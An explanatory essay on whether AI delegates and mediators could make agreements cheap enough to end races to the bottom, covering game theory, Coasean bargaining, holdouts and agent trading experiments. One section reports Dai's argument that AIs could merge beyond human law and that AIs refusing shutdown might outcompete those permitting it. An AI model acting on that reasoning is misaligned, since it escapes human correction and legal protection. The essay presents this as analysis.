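# Can AI-assisted coordination end races to the bottom?

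## Races to the bottom, externalities and proxies

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party gives up something they all value because those who keep it fall behind. The phrase usually refers to governments that cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses away from one another, but it can also describe firms that hold down wages and countries that match each other's armies. Some writers now expect advanced AI to end such races by making agreements much easier to reach and enforce. They assume that people know what they want but fail to get it because they cannot agree or cannot hold one another to their agreements. Game theorists and economists have studied this explanation since the 1950s, and it fits some failures well but hardly fits others.

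### Two firms and two kinds of game

Suppose two firms sew shirts for the same shops. Both owners would like to pay decent wages, but a firm that cuts wages can also cut its prices and take the other's customers. The numbers below show how each owner ranks the outcomes, given both profit and the wish to treat workers well. Higher is better, and firm A's number comes first.

| | B pays decent wages | B cuts wages |
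|---|---|---|
| **A pays decent wages** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts wages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pays decent wages, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by cutting wages. If B cuts, A gets 1 by paying decent wages and 2 by cutting. Cutting is therefore A's dominant strategy, the action that is best for a party whatever the others do, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 2 each, when they could have had 3. Neither owner has made a mistake, and neither can fix the outcome alone, because an owner who goes back to decent wages while the other keeps cutting drops to 1.

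Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two separated prisoners to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation payoff for cheating alone, R the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when both cheat, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In the shirt trade these are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each owner needs to know only his own payoffs to conclude that cheating is better for him. Talking doesn't help much, because if the two owners promise each other to pay decent wages, each will still do better by breaking the promise. To change this, they need something that lowers the payoff for cheating alone from 4 to less than 3.

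Trade has this structure too. In another of the encyclopedia's stories, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Suppose each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, where k is greater than 1. If they swap, each gets kV, which is more than the V each has if both keep their caps. But if only one of them hands over a cap, that person is left with 0 and the other has V + kV. Any market has to solve or avoid this dilemma, and doing so is much of the purpose of contracts and courts.

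Repeating a prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation easier to sustain, because players can punish cheating in later rounds. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not cheat in every round. The mathematician John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, pointed out that this result did not refute the argument for cheating when the game is played only once.

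A pure coordination game looks like a race to the bottom from the outside, because it can also leave the parties with an outcome that none of them likes. For example, two hospitals might each have to choose a patient records system, and gain only if their systems can exchange files.

| | B picks system X | B picks system Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks system X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks system Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

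Once the hospitals have settled on X, none is tempted to cheat, because a hospital that moves to Y only hurts itself. They need to agree on which outcome to pick, and a phone call may be enough. So a tool that just helps people find each other and talk could solve the hospitals' problem without helping the shirt makers.

### Moloch

Many people who write about AI now call these situations Moloch, after Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. His plainer term is multipolar trap, a situation in which many independent actors each act sensibly for themselves but together produce a result that is worse for all. Actors competing for some X get a chance to sacrifice another value for a little more X. Those who take it prosper, and those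 who refuse die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. In one of his examples, rats on an island start out with leisure for art. As the growing population strains the food supply, a sect that gives up art to forage outbreeds the rest, until no rat makes art.

The essay mixes the two kinds of game. A garment maker who cannot raise wages is in a prisoner's dilemma. But Alexander's opening example is a coordination game stuck at a terrible outcome. In an imaginary country, every citizen takes electric shocks for eight hours a day because custom obliges everyone to kill anybody who stops, objects or declines to join in the killing. If they all stopped at once, no one would have a reason to start again, so a signal that everybody saw and believed would be enough to end the practice.

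Alexander lists four restraints that have kept races to the bottom from destroying everything of value. First, resources are sometimes plentiful enough that nobody has to be ruthless. Second, there are physical limits, such as starved workers producing less. Third, firms must please customers and attract workers, and politicians must please voters. Fourth, people coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three. He is torn about the fourth, because he thinks technology could improve coordination a good deal, but probably not enough.

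Alexander considers several ways to escape these races. The usual one is government, which he reduces to agreements plus a means of enforcing them. Guilds, professions and circles of friends do the same on a smaller scale. But governments also compete, both for votes and with other governments. A single ruler above all competition would avoid this at the risk of tyranny, and real rulers still have to compete for the loyalty of their generals and officials. A community could wall itself off, but outsiders who kept racing would eventually outcompete it. Alexander ends by hoping for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every rival. The Gardener would end the competition by winning it, which is very different from the idea that many separate competitors might remain and use AI to agree on limits among themselves.

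Not everyone accepts how much he attributes to a single cause. The blogger thezvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, notes that this line of thought can make people gloomy about how the world must always work. The dialogue *Meditations on Mot* disputes the diagnosis itself. One character blames humanity's troubles on "Mot", meaning lack of technology, and another replies that the label is far too broad, because some of the troubles come from overregulation and others persist because science is hard. The first character agrees, then asks why the same objection doesn't apply to Moloch. The objection is fair against "lack of coordination" as an explanation for everything, but weaker against a particular case for which someone has written down who gains what by cheating.

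### Externalities and the price of a bargain

Races are one source of bad joint outcomes, but economists more often start from the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it. *Externalities* (Helbling 2017) describes the standard case, in which a polluter considers its own costs and profits but ignores its neighbours' medical bills or the tourists who stop coming, so it produces too much. Conversely, firms do too little research because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Races and externalities overlap wherever the parties harm one another, as when every fish farm on a lake empties its waste into the water they all use.

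For decades the accepted remedy was the one that Arthur Pigou proposed: tax the polluter by the amount of the harm. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, pointed to another possibility, that the two sides might settle the matter by private agreement. Economists now call this Coasean bargaining. His example was a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. The cattle do what a factory's smoke does, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, puts these numbers on it, with steers selling at $300 each:

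| Steer | Cost to rancher | Rancher's profit | Crop damage | Net gain to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $100 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 2nd | $150 | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| 3rd | $200 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4th | $250 | $50 | $100 | –$50 |
| 5th | $300 | $0 | $100 | –$100 |

A rancher who owes nothing for crop damage keeps five steers. The last two earn the rancher $50 in profit but destroy $200 of a farmer's crops, a combined loss of $150. If bargaining is free, the farmer can pay the rancher to cut the herd to three, and any payment between $50 and $200 leaves both better off. At $100, the rancher gains $50 and the farmer gains $100.

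If the law instead makes the rancher pay for all damage, each steer costs him another $100, and he stops at three on his own. The herd is the same size under either rule, and only the direction of payment changes. This illustrates the Coase theorem, which holds that when rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient result no matter who holds the right at the start. The economist George Stigler named the theorem and, as Schlag (2013) recounts in *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem*, was also the first to formulate it as such.

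Suppose instead that reaching a deal costs $200. The deal is worth only $150, so a rancher who owes nothing for the damage keeps his five steers and the loss continues. A rancher who must pay for damage still stops at three, because he would do so without a deal. When bargaining costs more than the deal is worth, the law affects what gets produced as well as who pays.

These transaction costs are the costs of finding a counterparty, negotiating terms and enforcing them. Coase also listed drawing up the contract and checking that the other side keeps to it, and he called the assumption that these costs are zero "very unrealistic". He repeated the warning in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), where he described the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with transaction costs. He observed that an exchange does not happen if it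 costs more than it would gain, and that a large part of economic activity exists to get round this obstacle. Money, for example, spares people the search for a partner who has what they want and wants what they have. The costless case is a benchmark for measuring how far real bargaining falls short.

Coase thought regulation might well do better than markets where smoke reaches a great many people. He also thought the party who causes the harm is not always the one who should change. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could stop it with a $90 device, or the neighbours could avoid the harm for $40. A $100 tax makes the factory buy the device, even though the neighbours' remedy is $50 cheaper. Friedman, in *The Swedes Get It Right*, summarises the argument in three steps: "Nothing works, Everything works, It all depends." In his account, it depends on transaction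 costs.

Some obstacles to resolving externalities would remain even if bargaining were easy. Helbling writes that bargaining also requires well-defined property rights and no hidden information. If nobody can check that a polluter took the precautions it promised, nobody will pay for them. Galiani cites a 1981 result by Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen in which free bargaining breaks down among three parties, because whatever two of them offer the third, it can tempt one of them away with a better private deal. Schlag doubts that economists can distinguish transaction costs from ordinary production costs at all, which would make it hard to know when cutting transaction costs is a gain.

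### Proxies

Unlike the farmer and the shirt makers, many people in competitive systems pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as test scores for learning, engagement for enjoyment, or profit for social benefit. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) traces the need for proxies to ranking. To choose between schools or job candidates, someone has to put them on a single scale with limited time and information. *The sterile society* adds that pursuing a complicated goal directly often takes too many resources, so competitors follow a simpler signal that tends to go along with it.

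A signal can stop tracking a goal when people aim for the signal instead. For example, a ministry may rank schools by test scores because pupils who learn more do better on tests. Teachers then find that drilling old test papers raises scores faster than teaching does, and the scores are no longer a good guide to what pupils know. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits the general point to the economist Charles Goodhart, who made it in 1975, and the familiar wording to Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

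Profit can also diverge from what people value. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers ill. As long as the customers don't know, competition favours the growers who use it, even though they are harming the people they sell to. In a proxy-optimizing economy, firms and AI systems are rewarded for a proxy and keep pursuing it after it no longer matches what people value.

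This failure differs from the shirt makers' race and needs a different remedy. The shirt makers knew what they wanted but could not reach it together. Their payoffs recorded what they cared about, so an enforceable agreement that moved them from 2 to 3 was a real improvement. In this second failure, the parties are pursuing the wrong thing, and they may be fully coordinated in doing so. If the table had recorded only profit, the best cell for both firms might have been a pact to keep wages low, and better coordination would have taken them there faster.

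One economy can suffer both failures, and each can keep the other going. Braganza calls it "lock-in" when people share a goal but competition over a proxy keeps them from acting on it. In his simulation, agents who care about the goal compete on the proxy, and the practices that score best spread. The agents drift towards the proxy, though their own motives keep them from switching to it entirely. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in real institutions. The school example fits the pattern. Every teacher there may prefer teaching to drilling, but any school that stops drilling on its own will fall in the rankings. An enforced agreement among the schools could stop the drilling, but the ministry would still rank them by test scores.

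## The case that AI could make agreement cheap

The schools and the shirt makers would each need a pact that costs less to make and police than it is worth. Several writers think AI can supply such pacts, and they usually start from Coase's list of transaction costs. Finding the other party, haggling, drafting and checking are mostly conversation and paperwork, which AI systems can do quickly and cheaply. The rancher and the farmer missed a deal worth $150 because reaching it would have cost $200. If software did the same work for $5, the rancher would cut the herd to three and the two would share a gain of $145.

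Coordination technology means tools that help parties find, make, keep and check agreements. The tools discussed here are built on AI. Some advocates imagine an AI assistant that bargains for each person, others imagine a neutral AI mediator, and one writer imagines AIs that make deals on their own behalf.

### A price for driving down the street

Krier makes the most sweeping version of this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that governments impose blunt rules on leaf blowers, traffic and factory smoke because neighbours cannot easily find one another, state exact terms and make a binding deal. Officials decide for them without knowing what each person would put up with or what would change their mind.

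Krier would give everyone an AI delegate, a system that negotiates or acts for a person or organisation, its principal. The delegate would gather information that no planner could collect, such as whether its principal can stand loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or would share a car to work if that added less than ten minutes. It would then bargain with millions of other delegates. Krier expects cryptography to keep the personal data private.

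Krier's main example is a diesel delivery truck driving past the home of a child with asthma. Today a city can close the street to trucks or leave it open. In his scheme, the family's delegate broadcasts a high price for entry, and the neighbours' delegates broadcast theirs. The truck's delegate compares the total with the cost of another route, then either pays or takes that route.

Suppose that 39 households ask for 5 cents each and the family asks for $4, so entry costs $5.95. A truck that can take another route for an extra $3 does so. A truck whose detour would cost $10 instead pays the households $5.95 to put up with its fumes, and saves $4.05. A ban would have made the second truck spend $10 to avoid harm that the residents value at $5.95, while free entry would have let the first truck cause that harm to save $3. No human could negotiate this deal at a profit, because talking to forty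 households would cost far more than $5.95.

Prices can also fall to zero or below if, for example, a neighbour in labour needs the fastest road to the hospital and the people the other delegates represent want her to get through. Krier suggests collecting small fees without lawsuits through reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part.

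The same system could organise large groups. Today, if a factory wants to increase its emissions, 10,000 residents might each lose a little but find it hard to organise. Krier imagines their delegates forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming one price for all of them. He compares this to a digital union and thinks it would matter most in poor neighbourhoods, where a polluter can now expect little resistance.

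A group deal can fail if one member holds out for a very high price. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner, Krier would have the owners join a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that because everyone receives the same price, an owner who inflates their figure gains nothing and may make the deal fail. People who keep naming huge prices might also have to pay a regular tax proportional to the price they claim.

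For some community decisions, Krier would have delegates switch from using money to a mode in which each person has an equal vote. He also accepts that somebody must decide who holds which right before any bargaining starts. The truck example gives residents the right to clean air, and the opposite rule would reverse the payments, as it did for the rancher and the farmer. Krier calls assigning these rights a constitutional choice, because it affects who ends up richer, and a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash. He would start from the rights that courts have established and leave changes to democratic politics. Governments or charities could pay for basic delegates for people who cannot afford one, much as they pay for public defenders.

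Krier limits the scheme to harms that can be priced, such as diesel fumes, noise or a blocked view, and excludes catastrophes. Someone who intends to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no payment would make up for a discovery that let a single person threaten civilisation. Krier leaves such dangers to the state, which would forbid some actions outright, define property rights and run the courts that enforce contracts. He calls the state in this role a "framework guarantor". Companies would set terms, within the law, for the delegates they offer, and each delegate would serve its user within those terms. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal delegates, though he concedes that making and testing a loyal one is the hardest part.

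### Markets and contracts

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make the argument more cautiously in *The Coasean Singularity?*, which considers AI agents that shop, apply for jobs or look for houses on someone's behalf. They think such agents could do the work behind transaction costs, from learning prices to monitoring compliance, at very low marginal cost. Agents can also spend longer on a negotiation than people would. One could open talks in January 2026 about a holiday rental for the summer of 2027, and carry on many such talks at once.

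Shahidi and colleagues expect the largest gains from market designs that economists worked out long ago but that require too much of people. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as workers and employers with one job each. Every worker applies to their first choice. Each employer keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and so on until the applications stop. Then no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. But the method requires full rankings, and few people will rank a thousand employers. An AI agent could infer a worker's ranking from a paragraph about what they want.

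Agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job seeker may want to know about maternity leave but worry that the question will count against her. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every question the law allows and passing on only the relevant answers, asking about leave no longer reveals her interest in it.

Shahidi and colleagues treat whether all this would leave people better off as an empirical question. When AI makes it nearly effortless to send a tailored job application, employers may receive so many that they choose worse. Firms may respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. A platform that supplies its customers with an agent may use it to steer them towards its own products. People could then face the same problem as the shirt makers, with each having a good reason to use an agent even if everyone ends up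 worse off.

Krier's truck also appears in *Scaling Trust* (2026), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The thesis cites Krier's essay and makes the same point about small sums, that nobody will draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution. ARIA has committed nearly £50 million to the programme, which includes an arena where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products.

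According to ARIA, agents can deal with one another on people's behalf only if they follow their users' preferences, are capable enough for the task, and can negotiate and verify when rivals hide information or attack them. ARIA leaves the first two requirements to the AI industry and works on the third, where it thinks progress is possible even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned".

ARIA also thinks AI agents could make kinds of agreement that people cannot. One agent might inspect another's code and simulate how it would behave. An agent might also use a commitment device, which prevents it from breaking a promise or penalizes it for doing so, so that others can rely on the promise. For example, a borrower now has to trust a lender to delete her financial history after deciding on a loan. ARIA wants agents that can prove, with cryptography or secure hardware, that they have deleted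 such data. This proof would allow deals that people now refuse because they can't check the other side's promise, whereas easier bargaining alone would only increase the number of familiar deals.

### Six tools and a warning about AI

Krier and Shahidi and colleagues write mostly about what individuals could do with agents. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) focuses more on groups and institutions. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and the series sketches tools that near-term systems could support. In April 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt and three colleagues at Forethought added a piece on "defense-favoured" coordination technology. They use that term because cartels and coup plotters could also use coordination tools, and they want developers to select designs that mainly help people protect themselves.

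The piece describes six tools. Fast facilitation would interview up to 300 people separately, draft a proposal and revise it until they could all accept it. Automated negotiation would give each party a delegate and have a neutral system look for a deal, using confidential information that either side could give it. Cheap arbitration would settle disputes, so that people could sign contracts they now avoid because they fear a long legal fight. Background networking would introduce people who could benefit from working together but didn't know of each other. Structured transparency would compare a public body's statements with its internal records and report discrepancies without publishing the records. Confidential monitoring would let an AI auditor examine one party's private data and tell the other only whether the first had kept its commitments.

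Forethought considers the last of these especially hard to build, because an auditor that a dishonest party could fool would be of little use in a high-stakes deal. But it also thinks the benefits of better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI. Competition pushes each AI developer to move fast, even if all of them would be safer going slowly. If developers could find an agreement and check that others were keeping it, they would be more likely to choose caution when caution was best for everyone.

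### AIs that merge

The oldest of these arguments, from Dai (2008) in *trade or merge?*, concerns agreements between AIs rather than humans. It starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep managers and staff working for the company's goals instead of their own. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this second problem. Two AIs would build a third to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then hand over to it everything they own and know. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it.

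Suppose an AI runs each shirt maker and scores outcomes as the shirt makers' table does. If the two AIs merge and give each firm's score equal weight, the new AI scores decent wages at both firms at 3, a wage cut at one firm at 2.5 (the average of 4 and 1), and cuts at both at 2, so it pays decent wages at both. Neither firm has a reason to undercut the other, because a single agent now runs both and counts the loss to one against the gain to the other.

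The merged AI's decision depends on the weights. If w is the weight on firm A's score and 1 − w the weight on B's, letting B alone cut wages is worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × 4, or 4 − 3w. That exceeds 3 when w is below one third, so the merged AI would then sacrifice A for B's benefit. Likewise, it would sacrifice B if w were above two thirds. The two AIs would still have to bargain over w before they merged, but they could not cheat each other afterwards.

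Dai concluded that a society of AIs might keep merging until only one was left. Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. That process could stop at two groups, because no third party would remain to check the last merger.

Dai described two consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots as long as the robots kept the peace with one another under the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so people could not count on shared laws for protection. Dai's second point was that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that does not, and could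 lose out to AIs that coordinate more easily.

A sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes another way AI could make coordination easier. Copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could take over much larger parts of the economy than any company runs today. The copies would share the same goals from the start, so they would not have to merge them.

### Five premises

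These proposals differ in who bargains and over what, but together they support a common argument that AI could end races to the bottom. It has five premises:

1. Races persist because agreement is costly.
2. AI lowers that cost.
3. The parties would then agree.
4. The agreements would hold.
5. They would serve what people value.

The first premise means that the two shirt makers would already have a wage pact if one were cheap enough to write and police. Krier relies on this premise most, since he blames transaction costs for disputes over everything from local parks to factory smoke. Forethought also thinks that many good deals fail because they are too hard to negotiate or monitor. Shahidi and colleagues need only the weaker claim that transaction costs shape firms and markets. Dai starts with agents that already want to cooperate, so he does not have to explain why races persist.

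They all accept some form of the second premise. Krier expects work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies, and ARIA writes that AI is already collapsing transaction costs. Dai's claim is about AIs dealing with other AIs, and would be true even if people still found it hard to agree.

The third premise requires the two owners to settle on a wage once they can talk with little effort, and Krier's coalitions require thousands of people to settle on a price. His bargaining club is meant to get them to agree. Forethought relies on neutral mediators for this, and Dai assumes that the AIs can agree on their weights. ARIA treats negotiation as something its researchers still have to build. Shahidi and colleagues think agents would make more deals possible, but do not assume that the market as a whole would reach a good outcome.

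Under the fourth premise, neither owner would secretly cut wages after signing. ARIA's programme depends on this premise more than on any other, because it aims to let agents bind themselves and check one another. Forethought would use arbitration and auditors, while Dai's merger leaves nobody with a separate interest in cheating. Krier would use escrow for small debts and courts for larger ones, but he recognises that a government can break its own promises because nobody stands above it to enforce them. He hopes that public prices and automated audits would make this harder to get away with.

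Krier's argument also depends on the fifth premise, because he expects faithful delegates to turn what people care about into prices and votes. ARIA shares this hope but leaves it to others to make the delegates faithful. Forethought thinks some versions of the technology would do good and others harm, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect open. Dai's argument doesn't need the premise. His merged AI would pursue whatever goals the original AIs had, so it would serve people only if those goals already did.

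## Bargaining through AI delegates

The shirt makers' table listed both owners' payoffs, but real owners don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose firm B has thinner margins than firm A, so a pact on decent wages would cost B money while A would gain from it. A could pay B to join, but A doesn't know how much B would lose, and B doesn't know how much A would pay. Even if both were certain to honour a signed pact, they might fail to agree on a payment that would suit them both.

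### A wage pact through a mediator

With a neutral mediator of the kind that Forethought proposes, the two owners might negotiate their wage pact like this:

1. Each owner talks to a delegate. A's delegate reads the firm's accounts, asks what the owner hopes to gain from better wages, and concludes that the pact is worth up to $60,000 a year to A. B's delegate does the same and finds that the pact would cost B $40,000.
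2. Each delegate reports to the mediator in private. It gives its owner's limit and lists what else the owner could trade, such as spare machine time or a later start date.
3. The mediator compares thousands of packages. It might find that B would take less cash if A passed on some school-uniform orders that it has no time to sew. Neither owner would have raised this first, for fear of looking desperate.
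4. The mediator proposes terms, and the delegates take them back to the owners. If no package works, neither side learns the other's limit.

AI can do nearly all the work of bargaining, from the interviews to the drafting. Shahidi and colleagues expect delegates to do best when people's preferences are simple. A house seller, for example, mostly weighs price against speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting, layout and dozens of other things.

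But none of this gives A a reason to report $60,000. If the mediator splits the difference between the two limits, every dollar A takes off its figure saves A 50 cents. Hiding the figure from B doesn't change this, because the mediator still uses it to set the price. B has the same reason to report a cost above $40,000.

### Why some good deals fail

Let v be what the pact is worth to A and c what it costs B, both in units of $100,000. Suppose each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each owner knows only their own figure. The pact is worth making whenever v is greater than c.

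If the mediator splits the difference, A's best report is 2v/3 + 1/12 and B's is 2c/3 + 1/4. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning neither owner can do better by changing strategy alone. With v at $60,000 and c at $40,000, A offers about $48,300 and B asks for about $51,700, so they make no deal and miss out on a $20,000 gain. A could have saved this deal by telling the truth, but always telling the truth would cost A more in deals that would have gone through anyway than it would gain A in deals saved.

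In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can get every worthwhile deal done while also making honesty each side's best policy, leaving neither side expecting to lose by taking part, and balancing its own books. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses this result as its theoretical benchmark. The theorem applies when two parties each have a private value and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making. It covers every bargaining procedure, including long conversations between highly capable delegates, because a mediator could collect both sides' limits at the start and carry out the rest of the procedure itself.

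The four goals conflict because making both owners honest can leave the mediator short of money. The mediator would have to stop each owner's report from affecting the price that owner faces. It could do this by charging A exactly c and paying B exactly v. Neither would then gain by lying, and every worthwhile pact would go ahead. But A would pay $40,000 and B would receive $60,000, leaving the mediator $20,000 short. In every deal, the shortfall would equal the whole gain from the pact.

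An outside donor could cover the loss, or the mediator could charge both owners a fee. An owner who knew the talks were unlikely to help them would refuse to pay, so the fee works only if both owners sign up before they know their own figures and can't leave afterwards. A trade association might manage this by enrolling its members for all their future disputes.

Without such help, the best mechanism for these values makes a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, or $25,000. The split-the-difference rule already achieves this, since 2v/3 + 1/12 reaches 2c/3 + 1/4 exactly when v − c reaches 1/4. To find the loss, let d stand for the gap v − c. Positive gaps of size d occur with density 1 − d, so small gaps are more common than large ones. The average gain per pair of owners is then:

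- with every worthwhile deal: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6
- with the best mechanism: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The best mechanism captures gains of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, which is 27/32, or about 84%. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

So cheaper bargaining helps a great deal, but only up to a point. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, makes a similar distinction based on earlier theory. When delay is costly, bargainers often agree quickly, and the remaining losses come from hidden information rather than the mechanics of bargaining. The rancher and the farmer could be sure of a deal once bargaining cost $5 only because each knew the other's figures.

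The loss is smaller in some settings. If everyone knows that the pact is worth at least $60,000 to A and costs B at most $40,000, a fixed price of $50,000 always leaves both better off. In a market with many buyers and sellers, each has little influence on the price and so has less to gain from lying. AI can help there by bringing more traders together.

### Checking what a delegate knows

A delegate that has read B's accounts and listened to B's owner for months may be able to estimate B's cost, c, quite accurately. If the mediator could inspect the delegate's records and confirm that nobody had coached it, that cost would no longer be private. If the mediator could inspect both delegates this way, the theorem would not apply. The mediator could set a price of $50,000, and no gains from trade would be lost.

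Inspecting only one side also makes every worthwhile deal possible, but the inspected side gains nothing. Suppose the mediator knows B's cost is $40,000 but has only A's word for what the deal is worth to A. Any price above $40,000 would rule out some worthwhile deals, so the efficient price is exactly $40,000, which only covers B's cost. B would therefore agree to be inspected only if A did too or paid B for it.

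Owners would also adapt to inspection. B's owner could complain to the delegate about wage costs all year, or hire a delegate that knew very little. Accounts and invoices are harder to fake than feelings, so inspection would help more in disputes about business costs than in disputes about how much someone minds noise.

### When effort is evidence

People can already prove, if crudely, that they want something by going to some trouble for it. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site objected that some transaction costs are useful for this reason. When a tailored job application took an evening to write, an employer who received one could infer that the applicant was interested. An AI system that writes a thousand of them saves applicants that time, but employers can no longer infer interest from the effort.

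The same reader offered a partial reply, which was that employers can use AI interviewers. The reader had just been impressed by one, but thought the contest between employers and job seekers might not end in a better market. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers interviewed by AI could do better than those interviewed by human employers. But interviews test ability, and many capable people will sit through one for a job they would turn down.

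A platform could restore the missing evidence of interest by, for example, giving each applicant two tokens a month to attach to the jobs they want most. Sending a token takes no effort, but because tokens are scarce, an employer who receives one knows that the applicant chose not to use it on another job. An evening spent writing an application conveyed the same preference but wasted the applicant's time. Until someone introduces such tokens, though, easier applications can make matching worse.

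### Holdouts

Deals become harder to reach as more people can veto them, even though markets work better with more traders. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which software turns the homeowners' private minimum prices into a single offer to the developer. He thinks homeowners would gain nothing by overstating their minimums, since everyone gets the same price.

That depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose there are ten owners and the developer would pay up to $100,000 each. Nine would accept $50,000 and one needs $60,000, so the lowest common price that satisfies everyone is $60,000. If any owner enters $90,000 instead, the price rises to $90,000 and the developer still builds. Every owner, including the one who padded the entry, gets $30,000 more. Only the risk of exceeding the developer's limit restrains them, which is the same gamble the shirt makers took.

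Owners do best by entering their true minimums if their entries can't move the price. The developer could, for example, offer every owner the same fixed price and let each delegate answer yes or no. Suppose each owner's minimum is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and the developer offers $80,000. Each owner then accepts with a probability of 80%. Ten owners all accept about 11% of the time, and forty all accept about once in 7,500 attempts, even though the average owner would have settled for $50,000. Delegates could run the vote in a second, but the odds would be the same. *Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) makes the general point that fully respecting the property rights of many sellers eventually eliminates all trade.

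Kominers and Weyl propose to fix each owner's share of the payment in advance and tax owners for the harm they do to others. Here is one way such a tax could work. The developer offers $70,000 to each of the ten owners. Nine would accept $50,000, but the tenth claims to need $300,000. The claims add up to $750,000, more than the $700,000 on offer, so the project stops. The tenth owner then pays a tax of $180,000, because the other nine have each lost a $20,000 gain.

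If she really needs $300,000, the $180,000 tax is worth paying, because losing the vote would cost her $230,000. If she really needs only $80,000, she won't pay the tax to avoid a $10,000 loss, so the project goes ahead and she bears that loss. The remedy allows such losses, and Kominers and Weyl promise only approximate protection for individual property rights.

Krier's other remedy is a regular tax on the price that each owner claims. At 2% a year, an owner who claimed $10 million to block the project would owe $200,000 annually, which would deter most people from blocking it forever. The tax is a much weaker deterrent when a sale is close. An owner who hears that the developer will arrive next month can raise a claim by $100,000 for an extra $2,000 a year. To prevent this, owners would have to fix their claims long before anyone knew which land a developer wanted. The usual form of this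 tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, also lets anyone buy at the declared price, so that owners don't claim too little. People deeply attached to their homes would then have to pay every year to keep them.

Krier would also require owners who veto a project to compensate the people it would have helped, such as tenants facing higher rents. Delegates could gather those tenants' claims for the first time, which would be an improvement. But the tenants would have a reason to exaggerate their losses, just as the owners exaggerate theirs.

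### What agents do when they trade

Experiments suggest that AI agents also miss deals for simpler reasons. In a test described on Imas's blog, Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good, assigned it another agent's good to obtain, and let it take one action per round. Small groups could barter successfully, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the trades succeeded. Twelve agents form 66 possible pairs, and an agent may have to trade through a third party to get its assigned good.

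Adding a central planner or letting the agents write IOUs improved the results only slightly. The agents could explain why money would be useful, but their IOUs never became money. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange with money, bids and offers, every agent got what it was looking for. Easy conversation therefore did not replace money as a way to avoid searching for a matching partner. Unlike real exchanges, the one in this test had no friction.

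*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market built at Microsoft. In one version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest-priced restaurant that offered what the customer wanted, such as a particular dish and live music. When the system gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers.

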